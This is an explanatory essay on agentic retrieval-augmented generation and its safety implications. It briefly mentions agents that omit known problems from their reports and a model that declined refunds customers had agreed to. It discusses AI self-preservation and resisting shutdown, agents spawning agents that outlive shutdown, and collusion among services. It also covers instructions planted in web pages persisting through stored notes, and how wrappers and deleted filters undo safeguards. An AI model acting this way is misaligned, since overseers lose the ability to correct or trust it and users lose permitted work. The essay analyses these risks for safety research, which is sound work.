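In agentic RAG, the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, as the literature assistant does at stage 3. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic RAG by who decides the next step, so a pipeline whose designer fixed the steps in advance does not qualify, even if it contains loops.

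On this definition, the number of searches doesn't matter. IRCoT, an earlier method, alternates between reasoning and searching, using each reasoning step as the next query. It may search many times, but its program runs a search after every step. A model that decides when to search has more control, even if it searches once, finds a clear answer and stops.

Self-RAG is a borderline case. Tang and colleagues call it an early step towards agentic retrieval because the model decides whether to search. Du and colleagues class it as a workflow because the model cannot change the procedure. They disagree only on how much control a model must have for the system to count as agentic.

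More control isn't always better. Tang and colleagues report figures from Adaptive-RAG, a system that sorts questions by difficulty. Answering took 0.35 seconds per question without a search, about 3 seconds with a single search, and about 27 with a multi-step search. For questions that needed only one search, forcing a multi-step search took nine times as long and lowered the score by 3.7 points on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. They conclude that a fixed workflow may be more efficient and reliable for simple questions.

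### A search as a decision process

*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic RAG mathematically, as a finite-horizon partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, a system chooses one action after another without seeing the full state of the world, and it must finish within a limited number of steps. This is a different team from the Mishra and Mishra who tested memory on refunds.

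| Symbol | Meaning | In the literature assistant |
|---|---|---|
| S | Hidden state: the knowledge in the collection that the answer requires | What the trials found |
| A | Possible actions: search, reason, use another tool, stop | A search for high-dose trials |
| Ω | Possible observations | The text of ten abstracts |
| O | Rule that links an action to an observation | The search engine |
| π | Policy: the probability of each action, given the working memory | The model |
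| M | Working memory | The question and everything found so far |
| T | Rule for how the hidden state changes | Usually no change, since a search leaves the papers as they were |

With q for the question, o for an observation and G for the step that writes the answer, a run that consists only of searches looks like this:

M(0) = {q}
a(t) is drawn from π(a | M(t))
M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {o(t)}
y = G(M(T)), once the policy chooses to stop at step T

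The policy should maximize the expected quality of the answer minus λ times the total resources its actions use, where λ sets how much resource use matters. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and each search carries a penalty of 0.05 after multiplying by λ. The system should search if doing so would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.85, but stop if another search would only raise it from 0.95 to 0.97. To stop at the right time, it needs a fairly good estimate of its chance of success.

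Mishra and colleagues list four properties that agentic RAG must have:

1. Iterative control: the policy can take several actions before it answers.
2. Dynamic retrieval: the system writes its queries as it goes, based on its working memory.
3. Tool-mediated interaction: a search is an explicit tool call that returns an observation.
4. State persistence: the working memory lasts from one step of the loop to the next.

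"State persistence" requires much less than persistent state. The working memory starts with only the question, and the process ends with the answer. A system that deleted everything after each answer would still have all four properties, but it would fail the reset test because it would have no store left to wipe.

The paper isn't entirely consistent on this point. It also states that agentic RAG must manage memory that persists across episodes, but its formal model has no place for such memory, and its examples of agentic RAG include ReAct with only a short-term scratchpad. Its classification treats memory across sessions as a separate feature that some systems have. The model could easily include this memory by starting the run from M(0) = {q} ∪ N, where N is the set of notes from earlier sessions.

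### What the loop adds in A-RAG

Du and colleagues set three tests for agentic retrieval. The model must be able to choose its own strategy, work through as many rounds as the intermediate results require, and base each tool call on what earlier calls returned. They built a system, A-RAG, that gives the model three tools:

- Keyword search looks for exact words. Each keyword's score is the number of times it appears multiplied by its length, so "Norwegian" appearing twice and "dose" three times give 2 × 9 + 3 × 4 = 30.
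- Semantic search compares the query's vector with the vector of every sentence in the collection.
- Chunk read opens a full passage of about 1,000 tokens, after the searches have shown only the matching sentences.

The model calls one tool at a time. The wrapper keeps a list of the passages the model has opened. If the model requests one of them again, the wrapper returns a short notice instead of the text.

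Du and colleagues compared this system with simpler ones on MuSiQue, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini judged whether the answers were correct.

| System | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.3% | 35.8% |
| Plain RAG | 38.6% | 52.8% |
| Loop with one search tool | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Loop with all three tools | 46.1% | 74.1% |

Letting GPT-5-mini control a single search tool raised its score by 13.4 percentage points over plain RAG, and the extra tools added another 7.9. The older GPT-4o-mini gained only 5.2 and 2.3 points from the same changes, which suggests that a model has to be fairly capable to make good use of control over search.

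Part of the first gain may come from reading more. The loop with one tool retrieved about 56,000 tokens per question on MuSiQue, ten times as many as plain RAG. But the full system did best while retrieving only about 5,700, roughly the same as plain RAG. Its advantage must come from choosing better what to read, though better tools account for some of that. A system with a cleverly built index can also perform well without giving the model control over the search. LinearRAG, which links passages that mention the same people or things, reached 62.4% with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, another system with a specially structured index beat A-RAG on two of the other question sets.

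A-RAG starts every question with an empty list of opened passages and nothing in its context from earlier questions. It therefore achieved its gains without memory across questions, a standing goal or a lasting backlog. This doesn't show that memory is useless for search, because the benchmark's questions are unrelated and its collection is fixed. Tang and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks all have fixed collections, so they don't test whether a system can keep up with new documents.

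According to Du and colleagues, A-RAG is the only one of the 18 methods they compare that passes all three of their tests. Systems that pass are less rare than this suggests. Their own version with one search tool also seems to pass, and so would the stage 3 literature assistant or almost any capable model with a search tool in a loop.

### Search systems and the four marks

Deep-research products, such as those from OpenAI and Google, are larger versions of the same thing. They may search the web for many minutes before writing a long report with references. Google has also introduced what it calls information agents. According to its May 2026 announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, a user describes something to watch for, such as a flat with certain features, and the agent monitors the web around the clock and sends a message when it finds a match. 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling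 out Search agents* (2026) reported that these agents began to reach AI Ultra subscribers in June.

As in the table of definitions, "within a run" refers to a short-lived version of the mark.

| System | Persistent state | Standing goal | Backlog | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | No | No | No | No |
| FLARE and Self-RAG | Within a run | Within a run | No | Yes |
| Agentic RAG | Within a run | Within a run | Within a run | Usually |
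| Deep-research product | Within a run, unless it has a separate memory | Within a run | Within a run | Usually |
| Google's information agents | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Literature assistant, stage 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The index in plain RAG survives every session, and deleting it would change the answers, so one could argue that plain RAG has persistent state. But people assembled the index, and even in the agentic systems that Tang and colleagues examined, the agent never modified it. A tester can distinguish such an index from the system's own memory by varying what happens in one session and checking whether behaviour changes in the next.

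While it works, an agentic RAG system has a short-lived version of each of the four marks. To find out where the trial's lead author went to university, it might split the question into three parts: which trial was the largest, who led it, and where that person studied. It keeps the name in its working memory, crosses off each part as it goes, and checks that the biography it found belongs to the right person. These short-lived versions are some reason to call the system an agent, since the one-day software worker had little more and still seemed to be one.

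The final check is often the weak point. Du and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from A-RAG with GPT-5-mini on MuSiQue. In about a third, the model had opened a passage with the right answer but other information distracted it. In only three cases, the model gave up and reported that it couldn't find the information. On another set of questions, it did so in 33 of 100 wrong answers, so its ability to recognize failure seems to depend heavily on the material.

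### Where the label comes from

In reinforcement learning, the agent is simply whatever chooses the actions in a decision process, and everything else is the environment. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to language models in the survey *Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models*. They split the policy into a part that reasons and a part that acts:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z)

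Here h is the history, z the reasoning and a the action. For researchers who work with such formulas, this is reason enough to call a search system an agent, especially if the model learned to search through rewards, as several recent ones did. But the formal sense excludes very little. Even plain RAG fits the notation of Mishra and colleagues, with a policy of always searching for the user's exact question and then stopping, and they exclude it only by requiring four additional properties.

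The word was also used in information search in the 1990s. MIT News reported in 1995 on Pattie Maes's research group, whose software agents looked for articles by keyword, author or source. One of them, Webhound, asked people about their interests, found other users with similar tastes and recommended web pages on that basis. *An intelligent agent for high precision text filtering*, a paper from the same decade, assumes that a software agent "acts on behalf of the user". In this sense, as in "estate agent", the word describes a relationship to a client rather than a way of working.

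Many researchers at the time also expected agents to show initiative. *Information Agent Technology for the Internet* defines information agents as autonomous software for the "proactive" discovery of resources. The review *Interface agents* quotes Maes's description of people and computer agents who both start conversations and monitor events. Agentic RAG that only answers questions lacks this initiative. The word "agent" was no clearer then than it is now. In *Software agents*, Nwana (1996) complained that its overuse hid how varied the research was.

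Today's researchers probably didn't get the label from the older usage, though that usage may make it seem natural. Mishra and colleagues trace agentic RAG to language models that use tools, such as ReAct and WebGPT, and don't mention Maes. Google's information agents are closer to the 1990s idea in both name and function.

Definitions based on the tool loop are a more direct reason these systems are called agents. Under Willison's definition, any model that runs a search tool in a loop to answer a question is an agent. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as embedding autonomous agents in the RAG pipeline, but also lists long-term memory among the components of an agent. If that list were a strict definition, A-RAG would not contain an agent, despite being agentic RAG, because it has no long-term memory.

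Some people call a system an agent even when the model has little control. *AgentWeave* (2026), a paper about efficiently sharing computers among programs that make many model calls, presents a "RAG agent" that has a model rewrite the question, then searches, then has a model write the answer. This description fits an ordinary workflow, but who chose the order of the calls may not matter much for the paper's purpose.

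Companies also have a commercial reason to use the word loosely. The consultancy Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for the rebranding of assistants and chatbots that lack significant agentic capabilities. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did, according to the Cyprus Mail. This suggests that marketing accounts for a good part of the usage. But the estimate depends on what Gartner counts as significant and covers all kinds of agentic AI, so it doesn't measure how many search products are mislabeled.

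### Which uses are defensible

Calling a search system an agent is reasonable if the model controls the search. A buyer can then infer from the label that the system may recover from a bad first query and that its cost and running time are hard to predict. The formal sense is fine in a mathematical paper, where readers know how broad it is. The 1990s sense suits a system that monitors news for someone. Calling a fixed pipeline an agent is misleading under any definition that separates agents from workflows.

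A buyer can test whether a model controls its search by tampering with the search results. In separate runs, the buyer might replace them with papers on another subject, abstracts that omit the necessary figures, or two trials that contradict each other. Plain RAG writes an answer each time. Corrective RAG runs a web search whenever its evaluator finds no correct document, whatever the reason. A model that controls its search should be able to reword the query, open the full papers or look for another trial, depending on what went wrong.

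Bent's definition would probably exclude even a system that passes this test, because a search makes no lasting change to its environment. Foster's, at least on the stricter reading, would exclude it because it has no memory across interactions. These are reasonable grounds for withholding the label, but they have little to do with how well the system directs a search.

### From answering questions to keeping watch

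Fairly small changes to the wrapper would turn agentic RAG into an agent in the stronger sense, much like stage 4 of the literature assistant. The system would need to keep notes between questions, hold a question open for months, return to sub-questions it could not answer, and use its record of failed searches to plan new ones. Each change is possible without the others, and none requires the model to control the search. *Evolve* (2026), for example, describes a system for small models that accumulates knowledge across sessions but does all its retrieval before the model starts to write. A-RAG, by contrast, gives the model control over retrieval but has no persistent state.

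Google's information agents add a standing goal and some initiative. PPC Land's *Google expands Search agents to all AI Mode languages for Ultra subscribers* compares them to a standing subscription to a topic. A standing request alone is weak evidence that a system is an agent. Since 2003, Google Alerts has emailed people when new pages match their saved search terms, and hardly anyone calls it an agent. Google's information agents have a better claim to the name if a model judges which pages are relevant, for instance by recognizing that an advertisement for a "quiet garden flat" meets a request for a home away from traffic.

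At present a search agent can learn to make the best use of its collection, but it cannot reorganize the collection to suit its searches. Tang and colleagues want to let the agent control the index as well. The literature assistant could then add the Norwegian trial, link it to related studies and remove a duplicate. Such a system would also meet Bent's requirement, because its changes, including any mistakes, would alter the results for everyone else who searched the collection.

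## What the distinction changes for AI safety

A search agent that can edit its collection may delete a trial by mistake, and the trial will still be missing when the next doctor searches. Some researchers worry about a far more serious version, in which a very capable AI system pursues a goal for years and people can no longer stop it. They propose building advanced AI that has no lasting goals and instead answers questions or completes limited tasks.

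### The argument for systems without lasting goals

Their argument has four premises:

1. A capable system with a lasting goal has reasons to keep running, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, almost whatever the goal is.
2. A system whose task ends with an answer has little reason to do any of this.
3. High intelligence does not require lasting goals.
4. Systems without such goals could provide most of what people want from advanced AI.

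The worry about lasting goals comes from the idea of an instrumental goal, one that helps achieve almost any other goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives self-preservation as the main example. The literature assistant cannot keep its review current if someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown. Today's assistant may be unable to act on this reason, or may give more weight to the doctor's wishes. Bengio and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to guarantee such restraint in a system more capable than people.

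An AI system has less reason to preserve itself when its task has a definite end. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses translation as an example. A translation system receives a text, and its task ends when it returns the translation. The system might know more history and chemistry than any person, because such knowledge improves translations, but continuing to exist after the task ends would not improve the translation it returned.

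Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made a similar case with Google Maps. It plans routes better than most people and shows the driver the best one, but it has no goal that would be furthered by tricking the driver into taking that route. Karnofsky called such software "tool AI" and expected even very advanced AI to work this way.

The premise about benefits is the hardest to establish. Drexler argues that a wide range of services, including one that develops new services, could do whatever a single general agent could. Bengio and colleagues make the narrower claim that a system without goals could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, and could check the actions that other AI systems propose.

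### What each proposal removes

| Proposal | Persistent state | Standing goal | Backlog | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Not addressed | Removed | Removed in effect | Not addressed |
| Drexler's AI services | Removed from some components | Replaced by limited tasks | Not addressed | Partly moved to separate critics |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | Removed between questions | Removed | Removed in effect | Kept and improved |

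Karnofsky's tool and agent differ in one instruction. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of his essay, both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the action to the user, whereas the agent carries it out. A tool in this sense can't work through a backlog by itself, because it never moves on to the next task unprompted. It can still have memory, as Google Maps does when it stores a home address.

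Drexler allows agents, such as self-driving cars, as long as their tasks are limited in scope and time. For answering difficult questions, he favours fixed copies of a model with no memory of earlier questions, partly because this makes it harder for them to coordinate a deception. Other systems propose competing answers and criticize them. Developers can still gather experience from all the deployed copies and use it to train a new version.

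Scientist AI removes the most of these functions. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another estimates the probability of an answer to a question. It keeps no state between questions, so the same input always gives the same result. Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, a range of available actions, and goals. They believe removing any one of these would prevent most loss-of-control risks, but they restrict both actions and goals in case one restriction fails.

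They also want the system to know how uncertain it is. It should average over theories T instead of settling on one:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) · P(T | data)

Suppose two theories explain the data about a new drug equally well, but one predicts no harm and the other a 40% chance of harm. A system that averages the two would estimate a 20% chance of harm (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4), while a system that relied only on the first theory would estimate zero. A safety filter that blocks anything above 1% would therefore stop the drug if it used the average, but approve it if it used the first theory alone.

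Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal requires persistent state to keep track of it, but fixed weights can also keep track of a goal. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, favours winning moves in every game without remembering any earlier game. Wiping an ordinary model's notes would therefore not turn it into a Scientist AI, so the Scientist AI proposal also changes training to give the system no reward for what happens in the world.

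Even then, its answers can change what they predict. If it announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the bank fail, but a prediction that the bank would survive might also have come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking how probable the event would be if the answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted it immediately.

### Whether agents outperform tools

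In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern replies that people will build agents because agents are better, and gives an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that waiting for people is slow. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When h, the person's share of the total time, is one half, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. Removing the person removes that limit. Gwern adds that drivers would rather arrive without driving than get advice about routes. Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people check a tool's suggestions less carefully as they come to trust it.

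The technical reason agents can outperform tools is that choosing actions helps a system learn and reason. An agent can do everything a tool does by taking no action except answering, so the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and only became superhuman after playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never reached.

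This is a strong argument for letting a model choose its next step, but it has much less bearing on whether to give the model lasting goals. Many of Gwern's examples concern choices during training or within one calculation, such as which examples to learn from or which part of an image to examine. The A-RAG search system became more accurate by controlling its own searches, even though it kept nothing between questions. A tool loop can therefore provide much of the benefit without a standing goal or a backlog.

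By 2026 people had built agents on a large scale. Codex and Claude Code edit software, OpenClaw works between conversations, and Google sells agents that monitor the web. Foster describes a growing number of deployed systems that act over time instead of only answering. Gwern's prediction that people would want such systems has held up, and Karnofsky's expectation that tools would remain the normal form of AI now looks much weaker.

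The spread of agents doesn't show how much autonomy people want them to have. Many coding agents still wait for a request and stop when they finish it, and OpenClaw's developers removed its feature for inferring follow-up tasks. The popularity of agents also doesn't show that they are safe, or that people couldn't choose something else. Karnofsky had already considered a race to build agents and concluded that it would require security measures against people who launched unsafe ones.

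### How a wrapper turns a tool into an agent

Another reply is that a tool does not stay a tool for long. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent:

1. Ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next.
2. Have other software carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the next question.
4. Repeat.

Each answer may be an honest estimate, and the weights never change. The question contains the goal, the growing context holds the memory, and the wrapper supplies the actions. Changing Karnofsky's instruction from explaining an action to executing it has the same effect. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described routinely giving a program the power to act with as little human input as possible once it answered a question reliably.

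The reply shows that a safe component does not make a safe product, but not that the component's design is irrelevant. Someone has to add the wrapper, and a company or a law can forbid adding it. Removing the wrapper also turns the product back into a tool, whereas a model that learned to pursue a goal in training keeps that disposition in its weights.

Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm an answer could cause and block the answer if the estimate exceeds a set limit. This filter could catch a dangerous plan that a user requests by accident, but someone who controls the whole installation could delete the filter. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security measures and regulation.

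### When many services act together

Limited services can also add up to an agent. Suppose one service searches for vitamin D trials, another ranks them, a third edits a review of them, and a timer starts all three every week. None has a standing goal, but together they keep the review current for years. If they read and write the same database, the combination has persistent state even though each service keeps no data between runs.

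Drexler accepts that combined services could behave like a single general agent, even if nobody intended it, and sees "no bright line" between agents and other systems. But he argues that a group of services offers ways to intervene that a single agent does not. A user can put the same question to two competing services, or ask one to find faults in the other's plan. Collusion would be hard between services with different information and opposing tasks, especially if they had no access to one another's past decisions.

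A shared database weakens that protection, because it lets each service access a record of what the others have done. Running all the services on the same model also weakens it, because a critic may then miss the mistakes it is supposed to catch. Drexler's case is therefore strongest for services that differ in more than their assigned tasks.

### Stored notes and planted instructions

An error in a single session usually ends with the session, unless the system has already acted on it, but an error in a notes file can return each time the assistant reads the file. An instruction that an outsider hid in a web page can also return this way if the assistant copies it into its notes. By the next session, it may look like the assistant's own conclusion.

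Foster traces this weakness to how models process text. Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, but a model interprets a web page with the same mechanism it uses for its user's instructions. Foster therefore asks which observations should be allowed to change an agent's goals, plans or beliefs. Existing security tools do not address this question, because planted text can influence an agent without breaking into a system or needing extra permissions.

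Persistent state can prolong the effect of harmful instructions. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance each week of picking one up. If it forgets everything at the end of each week, it will be affected for about half a week per year on average. If it saves every instruction and nobody removes one, the chance that it is affected in week k is 1 − 0.99^k. Over the first 52 weeks, this adds up to an average of nearly 12 affected weeks, more than 20 times as many.

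A corrupted record can mislead even a capable model. In Menon and colleagues' simulated investment fund, some models continued a weaker model's drift when its record was in their context. The record wasn't stored in a notes file, but a notes file loaded at the start of a session also enters the model's context.

Deleting all notes could also remove warnings and rules such as "ask before deleting anything". It is better to record where each note came from, so that the assistant could follow a rule from the doctor but treat a sentence from a web page as a claim to check. This takes judgement, and the assistant can be too sceptical, as when Claude Opus 4.8 declined to pay refunds that customers really had agreed to.

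### Goals that continue unobserved

A standing goal gives a system work to do when nobody is watching, which is useful when a new trial appears on a Sunday. But because the goal persists, the system may keep looking for ways around a refusal that would have ended a single request. The goal may also drift, and the system could then spend months on something nobody asked for.

How a goal ends matters as much as its content. A system that pursues a goal only while the doctor wants the result will stop when she changes her mind, if the message reaches it. If she withdraws the goal in a chat but the old instruction remains in a file, the next session may start the work again. Foster points out that agents can also start other agents that keep running after the first one is stopped.

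Shutting down such a system may also erase months of notes and unfinished plans, whereas a conventional program can usually restart without losing much. Foster regards this as a gap in today's software, which has no good method for preserving or transferring what an agent has accumulated. Users may therefore hesitate to switch an agent off, even if it never resists.

Standing goals can also make a system safer. A guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car has a standing goal, as does an assistant that never sends patient data outside the hospital. The danger Bengio and colleagues describe comes mainly from goals that reward ever more control over the world. A goal that has a spending limit and an end date, and is easy to withdraw, gives a system far less reason to seek control.

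### Work that begins unseen

A system with a backlog can begin a task that nobody has seen. Foster gives the example of an agent that monitors a company's rented computers. It detects a fault, starts more machines and runs paid diagnostic tools, and the company learns the cost afterwards. Each step may have been reasonable on its own, which makes it hard to find out later where things went wrong.

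A spending limit helps only if the wrapper checks it early enough. Suppose the limit is $50, the agent has spent $40, and its next task will cost $30. If the wrapper checks only after the task, the agent has already spent $70. Checking beforehand would prevent this, but it requires a good estimate of the task's cost, which can be difficult to make when the agent plans as it goes.

People also lose track of an agent that works continuously. By the time the doctor notices a wrong figure in the review, the decision behind it may be six weeks old, and later edits may depend on it. A written backlog can help by letting her see on Friday what the assistant plans to do on Monday and delete any task she dislikes. She could not do this if the model chose every step during the run. The backlog helps only if the assistant follows it and describes its tasks accurately.

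### Poor judgement about when to stop

Unlike the other properties, accurate self-assessment usually makes a system easier to control. An assistant that recognizes that a scan is unreadable can ask for help. Current agents often overestimate their abilities, and then they have no reason to ask. They also sometimes leave known problems out of their reports, so users may not realize they need to intervene.

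Foster wants agents to monitor their own use of money and computing time, so that they can simplify a plan or request more before they run out. But an agent so overconfident that it always expects its next attempt to succeed will keep using both until something outside it intervenes. Fixed limits on time, money and failed attempts remain useful because they do not depend on the agent's self-assessment.

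Good self-assessment makes a system better at achieving any goal, including a harmful one, because the system can tell which of its plans will fail. Scientist AI avoids this problem by estimating uncertainty carefully without having goals.

### Testing a model and testing a system

A developer can ask a model 10,000 separate questions and count the harmful answers. This test measures P(a | x, empty store), the probability of an action a given an input x and no stored state. In a product with persistent state, the probability also depends on the stored state m. After three months, the product behaves according to P(a | x, m), where m is a store that did not exist when the developer ran the test.

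If a model takes a harmful action in one of every 1,000 calls, and the calls are independent, a run of 1,000 calls has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one harmful action. Stored notes make the calls dependent, so nobody can calculate the product's failure rate from the single-call rate. A bad note can cause 50 failures in a row, or a good one can prevent a mistake from happening twice.

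The difference can be large, in either direction. In Yin and colleagues' household tasks, one memory system made a model perform much worse and another made the same model perform much better. The experiment measured competence, not safety, but testing only the version without memory would have given no basis for predicting either result.

Testers can separate the possible causes by running the same tasks under several conditions:

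| Condition | What a change in behaviour would reveal |
|---|---|
| Single calls | Nothing yet, as this is the baseline |
| Full wrapper with an empty store | The effect of tools and repeated calls |
| Full wrapper with a store from months of work | The effect of accumulated notes and tasks |
| The same store with one false note added | How far a single error spreads |
| The same store after the user withdraws the goal | Whether the system really stops |

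Even these tests can only sample what might happen. Foster notes that developers can inspect a fixed policy before they release it, but they cannot inspect plans that a system will only make while running. Scientist AI would be easier to test in this respect, because it would give the same answer to the same question next year. The literature assistant's notes will have changed by June, so it may behave differently than it did when it passed a test in January, even if its weights are the same.
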